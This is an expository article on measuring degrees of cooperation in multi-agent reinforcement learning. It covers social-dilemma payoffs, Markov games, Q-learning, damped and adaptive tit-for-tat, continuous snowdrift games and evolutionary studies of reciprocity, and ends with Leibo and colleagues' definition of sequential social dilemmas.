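# Degrees of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies

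## Social dilemmas, Markov games and policies

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, usually computer programs, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When the agents' interests partly conflict, researchers want to know how far each one cooperates. Classical game theory mostly sorts choices into two categories, cooperate and defect. A degree of cooperation is instead a number from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation). It can describe a single choice or a policy, which is the rule an agent follows to choose its action in each situation. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) argued that cooperativeness is a property of policies rather than single acts, and that in practice it usually comes in degrees. The argument draws on the game theory of social dilemmas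 and the mathematics of learning from rewards.

### Payoffs, greed and fear

In a social dilemma, people who each do what is best for themselves can all end up worse off than they needed to be. The smallest version has two players who choose at the same time between cooperating and defecting. Four payoffs describe it completely. R, the reward, goes to each player when both cooperate, and P, the punishment, when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. With the numbers 3, 1, 0 and 5 for R, P, S and T, a player earns:

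| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Leibo and colleagues count such a game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (3 > 1).
2. R > S: a cooperator would rather meet a cooperator than a defector (3 > 0).
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other (6 > 5).
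4. T > R, or P > S, or both: a player has some reason to defect (5 > 3 and 1 > 0).

The third condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that players do better by cooperating every round than by taking turns exploiting each other. If T were 7 instead of 5, players who took turns would average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 they get from constant cooperation, and it would no longer be clear what "cooperation" should mean. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, trace this condition to early work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it removed the advantage of taking turns. They leave it out of their own definition, and their sample game of Chicken (T = 4, R = 3, S = 2, P = 1) fails it because 2R and T + S both equal 6.

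The two halves of the fourth condition are called greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating back. Fear is P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses both words strictly for differences between payoffs, not for feelings. In the table above, greed is 2 and fear is 1.

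The three standard games differ in whether they involve greed, fear or both. In the table below, the Prisoner's Dilemma row uses the payoffs given earlier, and the other two rows use those of Leibo and colleagues.

| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed | Fear | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 | one defects, the other cooperates |
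| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |

The last column refers to Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction of game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after two arrested accomplices, each of whom can confess (defect) or keep silent (cooperate). If one player cooperates, the other gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If one player defects, the other gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*), even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

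In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other, and swerving counts as cooperation. The game involves greed, because a driver wins by holding course when the other swerves, but not fear, because swerving is the better reply to a driver who will not swerve. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who is certain to hunt the stag, but a hunter may doubt that the partner will. With the payoffs in the table, hunting the stag is the better choice only if the hunter thinks the partner is more likely than not to do the same.

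### Repetition and tit-for-tat

Players who will meet again can reward and punish each other. Researchers usually model an uncertain future with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a payoff t rounds away by γ^t. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it makes little mathematical difference whether γ represents impatience or the chance that the game continues for another round.

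The best-known strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. Axelrod argued that it succeeded because it never defects first, punishes defection at once, forgives as soon as the partner cooperates again, and is easy for the partner to understand. However, in a tournament held about twenty years later under much the same rules, it finished fourteenth out of fifty.

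In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner earns 3 in every round. One who always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every round after that. One who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If the discount factor γ is at least 2/3, neither kind of defection beats steady cooperation, and two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever γ is, so repetition makes cooperation a possible rational outcome but not the only one.

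### Two fishers in a bay

All of this assumes that each player picks one of two moves. Suppose instead that two fishers share a bay. Every morning, each decides where to fish and how long to stay out. The best catches are on a nursery ground where young fish gather, but fishing there lowers the stock for both fishers in later seasons. Overfishing is a standard example of a real social dilemma, and Leibo and colleagues suggest applying their approach to renewable resources.

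In this fishery, "cooperate" describes a pattern of behaviour over weeks or months, not a single act. A fisher cooperates by keeping off the nursery ground and going home early enough for the stock to recover, adjusting to what they see along the way. Steering east out of the harbour is neither cooperation nor defection in itself, and a ten-hour day may be harmless after a good breeding season but ruinous after a bad one.

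Such a pattern can also be more or less cooperative. One fisher visits the nursery ground every day, another visits one day in ten, and a third never goes there but regularly stays out two hours too long. There is no sharp point at which cooperation ends. The harm can build up from acts that are each negligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lakeside town where dumping a great many cans of garbage in the lake makes a perceptible difference, though adding one more can does not.

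To rank the three fishers by how much they cooperate, we must decide whether to count days on the nursery ground, hours at sea, or young fish removed, and these measures may rank them differently. None of them is the obvious choice, whereas some simpler games do have an obvious measure. In the trust game, for example, one player receives a sum and passes on any part of it, the amount passed on is tripled, and the second player returns as much as they like. The proportion that a player gives up can serve as that player's degree of cooperation.

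Leibo and colleagues stress two further differences between the bay and the payoff table. The fishers do not decide at quite the same moment, since each can see the other's boat leave and respond. Neither sees everything, so each must partly guess how many fish remain or what the other boat is doing behind the headland.

### Markov games, policies and values

A Markov game is the mathematical model that has room for all this. In the two-player form that Leibo and colleagues use, it consists of:

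- a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment (how many fish are on each ground, where the boats are, how late it is);
- an observation for each player in each state, which may show only part of it (the view from one boat);
- a set of actions for each player (move, cast the net, go home);
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions (fish breed, nets remove them, boats move);
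- a reward for each player at each step, which depends on the state and on both actions (the catch).

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. A payoff table like the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Markov game with a single state. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls a game mixed-motive when the players' separate rewards give them reasons both to cooperate and to compete. The fishers' game is mixed-motive.

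A policy, written π, gives the probability of each available action for every observation. For example, one of the fishers might go to the nursery ground with probability 0.1 when the other boat is out of sight, and otherwise fish in open water until two o'clock. Under this definition, a policy depends only on the agent's current observation. Tit-for-tat therefore counts as a policy only if the observation includes the partner's last move or the agent has some form of memory.

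The value of a pair of policies, for one player, is the discounted sum of rewards that the player can expect when both players follow them. For player *i*, starting from state s₀,

$$V_i^{\vec{\pi}}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i,2}+\cdots\right]$$

Here $\vec{\pi}$ is the pair of policies, and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward that player *i* receives at step *t*, counting from 0. The expectation averages over all the randomness in the policies' choices of action, the weather and the breeding of the fish.

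The discount factor γ can determine which policy has the higher value. Suppose a fisher can either land 3 crates a day indefinitely or strip the bay for 5 crates today and land 1 a day from then on. With γ = 0.9, the patient policy has a value of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and the greedy policy has a value of 5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 14. With γ = 0.3, the greedy policy has the higher value, about 5.4 against 4.3. The greedy fisher's rewards are the same 5, 1, 1, 1 that a constant defector earns against tit-for-tat, but the later rewards are low because the fish stock is depleted, not because a partner retaliates.

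The arrow over π denotes the joint policy of both fishers, since the value of one fisher's policy depends on what the other does. The four payoffs now become the values of pairs of cooperative and defecting policies. Leibo and colleagues call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma when these values satisfy the inequalities listed earlier.

### How agents learn a policy

Agents learn these policies through reinforcement learning. An agent acts, receives rewards, and shifts toward the actions that have led to more reward over time. Many methods do this by estimating action values, or Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best possible policy only needs to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

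Q-learning improves the estimates one experience at a time. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s′*, the agent makes the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

where α sets the size of the step. Say the current estimate is 10, the reward is 2, the best action in the next state has an estimate of 12, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. Experience then suggests 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 10.28. (Another family of methods, policy gradients, skips this detour and adjusts the action probabilities directly.)

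A table of Q-values works for small problems but not when the observation is an image, because there are too many possible images. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the observation and outputs one estimate per action. The default network of Leibo and colleagues was tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units and eight outputs, one for each action. Their agents explored by acting at random, on every step at first and on a tenth of steps by the end. Each agent also stored its recent experiences, 100,000 by default, and trained on random samples from them. New experiences replaced old ones so that the network could adapt as the other agent's behaviour changed.

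The central difficulty of multi-agent learning is that whenever one agent improves its policy, the other agents' environment changes. Each agent in these experiments treated the other as part of the environment and did not reason about what the other was learning. For a single agent with finitely many states and actions, Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the step sizes meet certain conditions. Du and colleagues point out that this guarantee no longer holds with two learners, because each one's environment keeps changing as the other learns.

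In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself or, more loosely, against agents that learn by the same method. This is convenient because it needs no outside partner, but it does not favour cooperation. Early in training, both agents act roughly at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if the partner chooses each move with equal probability, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, so defection looks better from the start.

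Even in the Stag Hunt, two learners can settle on hares although both would do better with the stag. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does, while the stag is worth 4 if the partner also hunts it and nothing otherwise. Against a partner who chooses by coin flip, the stag averages only 2. The learning rule can also affect how likely the learners are to coordinate. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* confirms earlier findings that optimistic learners coordinate better in this game. Whatever the outcome, training produces estimates of reward and a policy built on them, and the researcher still has to work out how cooperative that policy is.

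## Degrees of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

It helps to quantify cooperation in a single choice before quantifying it in a whole policy. *The Trader's Dilemma* (Verhoeff, 1992) lets each player of the Prisoner's Dilemma choose any degree of cooperation from 0 to 1. The name, added in a 1998 revision, refers to two traders who swap a box of rice for a box of beans. In the original dilemma, each box is either full or empty, but real traders can also bring a nearly full box and hope that nobody notices the difference.

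### Payoffs for partial cooperation

If a player chooses degree *a* and the partner chooses *b*, Verhoeff gives the player

$$p(a,b)=ab\,R+a(1-b)\,S+(1-a)b\,T+(1-a)(1-b)\,P$$

When each degree is either 0 or 1, three of the terms vanish and the remaining one is the usual payoff. In between, the formula gives a weighted average of the four payoffs, which is known as linear interpolation.

With the standard payoffs R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5, if one player chooses a degree of cooperation of 0.8 and the other chooses 0.4, the more cooperative player earns 0.32 × 3 + 0.48 × 0 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 1.48. For the other player, the weights on S and T are swapped, which gives 0.32 × 3 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.48 × 5 + 0.12 × 1 = 3.48. The less cooperative player always earns more, by the difference in degrees times T − S (here 0.4 × 5 = 2).

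Partial cooperation does not soften the dilemma in a single round. As a player raises its own degree, its payoff changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}=-\big[\,b\,(T-R)+(1-b)\,(P-S)\,\big]$$

The bracket is an average of greed (T − R) and fear (P − S), weighted by the partner's degree of cooperation. Both are positive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a player's payoff falls as *a* rises from 0 to 1. Against a partner at 0.4, the payoff falls by 1.4 per unit of *a*, so the player at 0.8 could raise its payoff from 1.48 to 2.60 by defecting completely. In one round, therefore, an intermediate degree is never a best reply, and mutual defection remains the only equilibrium.

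In some games, a little cooperation on both sides leaves both players worse off than none. With the standard payoffs, two players who both choose degree *a* earn 1 + 3*a* − *a*² each, which rises steadily from 1 to 3. But Verhoeff also considers a game in which mutual defection pays 2¾ instead of 1. Two players at one third then earn only 2⅔ each, less than if neither had cooperated. At low degrees, much of the weight falls on the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other, and those pay 2.5 on average. The dip occurs whenever that average, (S + T)/2, is below P. In Verhoeff's example, the players do better than mutual defection only above two thirds, so a pair that builds up trust in small matched steps would be worse off for most of the way.

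### A degree is not a probability

A degree of cooperation between 0 and 1 could also be a probability of cooperating. Instead of always bringing a half-full box, a trader could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to bring a full box or an empty one. If two players cooperate independently with probabilities *a* and *b*, both cooperate with probability *ab*, and the other three outcomes have probabilities *a*(1 − *b*), (1 − *a*)*b* and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Verhoeff's formula therefore also gives their expected payoffs.

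In much of the literature on repeated games, the probability of cooperating varies continuously, but each round still ends in either full cooperation or full defection. A reactive strategy consists of two such probabilities, one for after the partner has cooperated and one for after the partner has defected. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) gives the average payoff when two reactive strategies play each other as the same four-term sum, with each player's long-run frequency of cooperation in place of a degree. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls the difference between the two probabilities a player's "degree of reciprocity", which is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores what the partner did.

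What differs is what the partner sees. A half-full box reveals a degree of 0.5 at once. A full box reveals almost nothing about the probability behind it, and even after a hundred rounds an estimate of that probability will typically be off by about 0.05. The difference can change how a partner responds. Suppose the partner cooperates fully after receiving at least half a box and defects otherwise. A trader who always brings half a box gets full cooperation every time, while the coin-tosser gets it in only half the rounds. (Against plain tit-for-tat the two earn the same on average, because copying treats every bean alike.)

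Degrees of cooperation also allow strategies that have no counterpart in the all-or-nothing game. Verhoeff credits Renze de Waal with one that opens with a secret degree, say 0.97, as a signature. If the partner opens with exactly the same degree, the strategy cooperates and then plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it defects from then on. This lets it recognise a copy of itself after one move, which is impossible when the only choices are full cooperation and full defection.

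### When payoffs curve

Verhoeff chose linear interpolation because it is simple, and noted that it is one of infinitely many ways to fill in the payoffs. Curved payoffs can produce stable intermediate degrees of cooperation. The best-studied case is the continuous snowdrift game, in which two people are stuck behind the same snowdrift and each decides how much to shovel. A player who invests *x* while the other invests *y* earns B(*x* + *y*) − C(*x*), where B is the benefit of the total investment and C is the cost of the player's own. When each player invests either fully or not at all, the payoffs have the same order as in Chicken.

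In *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, Sasaki and Okada (2015) worked out what happens when both functions are quadratic. They simulated populations of 10,000 players who tend to copy others with higher payoffs and sometimes change their investment slightly at random. Two of their settings are similar but lead to different outcomes. The payoffs below follow from their functions.

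| | Setting that merges | Setting that splits |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a total investment *z* | 7*z* − 1.7*z*² | 6*z* − 1.4*z*² |
| Cost of investing *x* | 4.6*x* − *x*² | 4.8*x* − 1.6*x*² |
| Payoff when everyone invests 0.5 | 3.25 | 2.60 |
| Payoff to one player who invests 0 or 1 when all others invest 0.5 | 3.075 | 2.65 |
| Average payoff when half invest 1 and half invest 0 | 2.65 | 2.30 |

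In both settings, a small increase in investment raises a player's payoff while everyone invests less than 0.5, and a small cut raises it while everyone invests more. A uniform population therefore moves toward 0.5. In the merging setting it stays there, because anyone who invests more or less than the others gets a lower payoff. Investing 0.5 is thus a best reply to itself, which cannot happen in Verhoeff's game. Even when Sasaki and Okada started this population as a mixture of full investors and non-investors, the two groups gradually merged into one.

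In the other setting, a player gains by moving away from 0.5 in either direction. The simulated population started at zero, climbed to 0.5 and then split into high contributors, who moved toward full investment, and low contributors, who moved toward none. Each step raised the payoff of the player who took it, yet a complete split lowers the average payoff from 2.60 to 2.30. With quadratic functions, a split requires a cost curve that flattens out more sharply than the benefit curve, so that extra investment adds little cost for a player who already invests heavily. If each extra unit costs more than the last, the population never splits.

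*The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors* (2004) had already reported that uniform populations can split into cooperators and defectors. Hauert (2007) suggested calling this split the "Tragedy of the Commune" when it occurs in human societies, because very unequal contributions to a common effort can offend people's sense of fairness and cause conflict. Sasaki and Okada add that merging happens over a wider range of payoffs than splitting.

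The table also shows that when payoffs are nonlinear, cooperating to a given degree can yield a different payoff from cooperating with that probability. In the merging setting, two players earn 3.25 if each invests 0.5, but average 2.65 if each tosses a coin to choose between investing 0 and 1.

However, curvature alone cannot sustain an intermediate level of cooperation. In the snowdrift game, the shoveller also benefits from its own work because it gets out of the house. If the whole benefit goes to the partner, a player earns B(*y*) − C(*x*), and its own investment only lowers its payoff, whatever the shape of the curves. *Effects of neighbourhood size and connectivity on spatial Continuous Prisoner's Dilemma* states that when players meet at random, investments shrink to zero from any starting level. Cooperation in such a game needs some other support, such as a partner who responds to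 it.

### Damped tit-for-tat

In the all-or-nothing game, a player punishing a defection can vary only how long and how often it retaliates. When cooperation comes in degrees, it can also vary how severely it retaliates. But Pavlov, which keeps its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one, has no obvious continuous form. A trader who brought half a box and earned a disappointing 2.25 knows to change the amount, but not whether to bring more next time to encourage the partner or less to punish.

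Tit-for-tat is easier to adapt. Verhoeff's damped tit-for-tat starts with full cooperation and then gives a little more than it received:

$$a_0=1,\qquad a_{t+1}=d+(1-d)\,b_t$$

*a* is the strategy's own degree of cooperation, *b* is the partner's, and *d* is a damping factor between 0 and 1. With *d* = 0 the strategy copies the partner exactly, and with *d* = 1 it always cooperates fully. With *d* = 0.25, it cooperates to degree 0.625 after receiving a half-full box and 0.25 after receiving an empty one.

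A strategy this mild may invite exploitation. Verhoeff uses Axelrod's criterion, collective stability: if everyone else plays the strategy, no single player can earn more by playing something different. With γ as the discount factor, damped tit-for-tat passes if and only if

$$(1-d)\,\gamma\;\ge\;\max\left\{\frac{T-R}{R-S},\;\frac{T-R}{T-P}\right\}$$

The right-hand side is 2/3 for the standard payoffs. If γ is above 8/9, any damping up to 1/4 is safe.

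The proof considers a partner that holds back a small amount in the first round. The partner gains T − R for each unit held back, or 2 with the standard payoffs. In the next round, damped tit-for-tat lowers its own degree by 1 − *d* per unit held back. Each unit of that reduction lowers the partner's payoff by between 3 and 4, depending on how cooperative the partner is in that round. Later rounds are unaffected because the strategy remembers only one round. The discounted loss per unit held back is therefore at least 3(1 − *d*)γ, and if this is at least 2, the partner does at least as well by cooperating fully. Damped tit-for-tat then cooperates fully too, so the partner faces the same choice in the next round and can do no better than to cooperate throughout.

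The condition implies that, with these payoffs, small defections are the hardest to deter, which cannot be seen in the all-or-nothing game. With γ = 0.9 and *d* = 0.3, which is slightly too much damping, constant cooperation is worth 30. A partner who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 2.2 in each later round, worth only 24.8, so the reply is strong enough to deter full defection. But it does not deter a partner from always bringing a box that is nine-tenths full, which earns 3.2 in the first round and about 2.98 in each later round, worth 30.05.

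Damping lets players recover from mistakes. If two plain tit-for-tat players end up at different degrees by accident, they swap those degrees back and forth forever. If both use *d* = 0.25, a player that falls 0.4 short of full cooperation gets a reply that is 0.3 short, then falls 0.225 short itself, and so on until the error fades. More damping makes recovery faster but the deterrent weaker. Verhoeff advises punishing just enough to make defection unprofitable, and adds that people often punish more severely than the original offence.

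Damped tit-for-tat is flawed in that it keeps giving *d* in every round to a partner who never cooperates. Verhoeff's adaptive version replaces *d* with *d·a*ₜ, where *a*ₜ is the strategy's own last degree of cooperation. Against constant defection with *d* = 0.25, its degrees are 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and so on, approaching zero. For this version, Verhoeff proves only that constant defection cannot invade, which holds with the standard payoffs if γ is at least 4/7. However, if two players using it ever both reach exactly zero, they stay there.

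### Inertia, incentive and forgiveness

Le Gléau, Marjou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Circular and Asymmetric Cooperation in a Multi-player Graph-based Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, built a continuous tit-for-tat that addresses both problems. It has two parts. One sets the next degree of cooperation:

$$a_t=\lambda\,a_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)\big[d_{t-1}+(1-d_{t-1})\,b_{t-1}\big]$$

The bracket is Verhoeff's damped reply. The inertia λ mixes it with the player's own last degree, so that the player changes course gradually. The damping, which Le Gléau and colleagues call an incentive because it invites the partner to do better, now varies over time:

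$$d_t=\max\{0,\;d_{t-1}+\beta\,(b_{t-1}-a_{t-1})\}+d_0X_t$$

It rises when the partner gives more than the player and falls when the partner gives less, at a speed set by β. *X*ₜ provides the random forgiveness. It is usually 0, but with some small probability it equals 1 and briefly makes the player more generous than the partner has earned. Without it, two players whose degrees and incentives have all fallen to zero could never start cooperating again.

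Consider two players who both use the rule, start at the same degree and have random forgiveness switched off. Their degrees stay equal, so neither ever gives more than the other, and the incentive stays at its starting value *d*₀. Subtracting the rule from 1 gives the shortfall from full cooperation:

$$1-a_t=Q\,(1-a_{t-1}),\qquad Q=\lambda+(1-\lambda)(1-d_0)$$

Each round multiplies the shortfall by *Q*, so $a_t=1-Q^t(1-a_0)$. With λ = 0.6 and *d*₀ = 0.3, *Q* is 0.88. Starting from zero, the players reach 0.12 after one round, about 0.47 after five, 0.72 after ten and 0.92 after twenty. If the incentive were zero, *Q* would be 1 and the players would stay where they started.

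Against a constant defector, the rule needs to stop giving. With β = 0 it does not: the player's degree settles at 0.3, which with the standard payoffs costs it 0.3 a round for as long as the game lasts. With a positive β, the incentive shrinks in each round by β times the player's last degree. Inertia keeps that degree at λ*ᵗa*₀ or higher, so the reductions add up to at least β*a*₀/(1 − λ) in the long run. They are certain to use up the whole incentive if

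$$\beta\;\ge\;\frac{d_0\,(1-\lambda)}{a_0}$$

Once the incentive is gone, the player's degree of cooperation falls by a factor of λ each round and approaches zero. With the values above, a β of at least 0.12 is enough for a player that starts at full cooperation.

This proof does not cover the simulations that accompany it, because its condition divides by the starting degree *a*₀, which Le Gléau and colleagues set to zero, so no value of β can satisfy it. The conclusion still holds for the settings they favour. With β = 0.6 and a start at zero, the player's degrees against a defector are 0.12, 0.19, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.10, and the incentive is gone by the fourth round. (Applying the argument from the second round on, when the degree is 0.192 and the incentive 0.228, gives a threshold of 0.475, which 0.6 exceeds.) The player loses about 0.94 points in total, however long the game lasts. With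 random forgiveness, the total loss has no limit, because the player loses a little more each time it forgives a defector.

In *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues tested three versions of the rule in a coin-collecting game. The rule was one component of agents that also used learned policies. They measured the agents' total reward, incentive compatibility and safety. Incentive compatibility is how much better a player does by cooperating than by defecting against agents that use the strategy. Safety is what an agent gains or loses by using the strategy instead of defecting when all the others defect. The figures below, in hundredths of a point per step, are for a setting in which agents can help each other in pairs.

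| Version | Total reward | Incentive compatibility | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant incentive (β = 0) | 66.7 | 2.1 | −6.6 |
| Adaptive incentive (β = 0.6) | 62.7 | 14.7 | 0.6 |
| Adaptive incentive and random forgiveness (probability 0.1) | 62.8 | 14.5 | −0.4 |

As the algebra predicts, the adaptive incentive nearly eliminates the loss to defectors and makes cooperating with the agents clearly worthwhile, though it slightly reduces total reward. The evidence for random forgiveness is weaker. Le Gléau and colleagues credit it with recovering the lost reward, but here it recovers almost none. In a second setting, where each agent can help only the next one in a ring, reward rises from 61.3 to 64.9, but that result comes from three runs with a spread of about 3 points. The experimenters also told the agents exactly how cooperative everyone had been, so these figures test the rule under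 ideal information.

### Reciprocity under evolution

Verhoeff's stability condition rules out strategies that earn more than damped tit-for-tat but not strategies that earn the same, such as always cooperating. André and Day (2007), in *Perfect reciprocity is the only evolutionarily stable strategy*, applied a stricter test, in which a rival that ties with the established strategy must do worse once it meets its own kind, and reached a conclusion that excludes damping. *Evolutionary dynamics of the continuous iterated prisoner's dilemma* examines a limited set of strategies and finds that a generous strategy earns as much as possible against its own type, but that uncooperative strategies can always invade its equilibrium.

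In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) argue that lessons about reciprocity from the all-or-nothing Prisoner's Dilemma do not apply to choices that vary continuously, and that repeated interaction alone does not explain how cooperation evolved.

In their game, two players each receive an endowment of 1. The first mover can pass any part of it to the second, who sees the amount and can then pass back any part of their own endowment. The experimenter doubles both transfers. A player who gives *x* and receives *y* before doubling ends up with 1 − *x* + 2*y*. Apart from the order of moves, this is Verhoeff's formula with R = 2, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 3.

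A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a response function, which sets each later transfer according to the partner's latest one. Efferson and colleagues distinguish several kinds of response:

- Perfect reciprocity matches the partner's transfer exactly.
- Escalating reciprocity gives more than it received whenever possible, and two such players end up at full cooperation. Damped tit-for-tat is an example.
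- De-escalating reciprocity gives less than it received, and two such players end up at full defection.
- Ambiguous reciprocity gives more in reply to low transfers and less in reply to high ones. A player that answers nothing with 0.3 and everything with 0.8 would settle at 0.6 with a copy of itself.

The simulated populations had 40 groups of 24 individuals, who paired off within their groups and usually played 100 rounds. Strategies that earned more left more descendants, with occasional mutations and some migration between groups. Whether cooperation lasted depended on how many parameters defined a strategy. With two parameters, one for the opening transfer and one for the response, ambiguous reciprocity was impossible, and cooperation evolved and lasted under a wide range of conditions. Ambiguous reciprocity became possible with three parameters, one for the opening transfer and one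 for each end of a straight response line. Cooperative strategies still spread in many of these runs but never lasted, even when everyone started as a perfect reciprocator, when pairs played 1,000 rounds, or when transfers quadrupled in value instead of doubling.

Efferson and colleagues attribute the collapse to drift, or random change that selection does not correct. Once nearly everyone opens high and escalates, everyone gives everything. Because low transfers no longer occur, players' responses to them don't matter, and the degree of escalation drifts. Some degrees of escalation resist ambiguous strategies, while others very close to them do not. A little drift therefore lets ambiguous strategies invade, and de-escalating strategies then displace them. Since ambiguous players also disappear, field researchers should expect to see few of them, which may be why most models leave them out.

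A calculation with damped tit-for-tat shows how drift can let the ambiguous player described above spread among cooperators. At *d* = 0.25, this player settles into giving 0.68 and receiving 0.76, and earns 1.84 a round. It cannot spread, because two full cooperators earn 2 each. At *d* = 0.6, it gives 0.75, receives 0.90 and earns 2.05. A population of cooperators looks the same at either value of *d*. Other kinds of skimming also earn more than full cooperation at *d* = 0.6, so the calculation does not explain why ambiguous reciprocity in particular is so destructive, and that part of the argument rests on the simulations.

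None of this contradicts Verhoeff's proof, which allows for invaders of every kind, ambiguous ones included. The two analyses ask different questions.

| | Verhoeff | Efferson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | simultaneous | one after the other |
| Length of the game | random, set by the discount factor | fixed, usually 100 rounds |
| Established players | all use the same *d*, which never changes | finite groups whose strategies mutate and drift |
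| Test | can one newcomer earn more than the others? | which strategies remain after many generations? |

The most important assumption is that *d* stays fixed. If it does, and is small enough, reciprocity holds. A programmer can keep *d* fixed by writing it into an agent's code, as Le Gléau and colleagues did with their starting incentive and the rule for changing it. When learning or selection also shapes the reply rule, cooperation itself removes the pressure that would keep *d* within the safe range.

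Efferson and colleagues repeated the entire study with mistakes that made transfers vary around their intended values. Strategies with three or more numbers fared as before. Even with two numbers, cooperation now spread so slowly that repeated interaction could not establish it over the long periods they simulated. Mistakes can stabilise cooperation in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and one might expect them to help here too, since occasional low transfers would keep selection acting on the responses.

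Competition between groups, in which richer groups tended to replace poorer ones, restored cooperation. On its own, it did so only under a delicate combination of conditions, including low migration and contests that the richer group nearly always won. Combined with repeated play inside groups, it often produced far more cooperation than the sum of the two separate effects, hence "super-additive" in the title. Groups of escalating reciprocators are rich, and their advantage over other groups can outweigh the damage from drift. The strategies that evolved were typically generous and escalating toward members of the same group, and stingy and de-escalating toward outsiders.

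Efferson and colleagues then looked for this pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka, two horticultural groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. Pairs of adults played the game once, with five kina each, about half of a high daily wage for informal work. Second movers stated in advance how they would respond to every possible transfer. First movers gave more to members of their own group. Second movers tended to escalate with their own group and de-escalate with the other group.

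Only the model that combines repeated play with group competition reliably predicts both parts of that pattern, so the experiment supports that model's account of how human reciprocity evolved. The experiment is a weaker test of the claim about collapse, because each pair played a single round and the drift that undoes reciprocity in the simulations takes generations.

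## From cooperative actions to cooperative policies

Traders who swap boxes of rice and beans choose their degree of cooperation directly, by deciding how much to put in the box. An agent in a Markov game can only move, turn or fire a beam, so researchers have to judge how cooperative it is from the behaviour its whole policy produces. Leibo and colleagues developed a way to do this and tried it on two small video games. Researchers still use their definition of a sequential social dilemma, although it handles degrees of cooperation awkwardly.

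### What a payoff table leaves out

Leibo and colleagues argue that a two-by-two payoff table misses five features of real social dilemmas. The dilemma of the two fishers in the bay has all five: it unfolds over time, "cooperate" and "defect" describe policies, cooperativeness may be a matter of degree, the players decide only roughly at the same time, and each has only partial information. To model these features while keeping the mixed motives of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Leibo and colleagues let agents learn in a Markov game, then worked out the payoff table that would result if each agent had to choose its entire policy once, at the start.

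### The definition

A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game with more than one state and two sets of policies. The set Π^C contains policies that count as cooperation and Π^D contains policies that count as defection. No policy belongs to both. Take one policy from each set, start the game in state *s*, and let the two players follow every combination of the two policies. The resulting values are the four payoffs:

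| Player 1's policy | Player 2's policy | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperative | cooperative | R(*s*) | R(*s*) |
| cooperative | defecting | S(*s*) | T(*s*) |
| defecting | cooperative | T(*s*) | S(*s*) |
| defecting | defecting | P(*s*) | P(*s*) |

The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these four numbers satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues call the table of these numbers an empirical payoff matrix. They do not specify whether the inequalities must hold for every pair of policies from the two sets or only for some, but in their experiments they average over many pairs.

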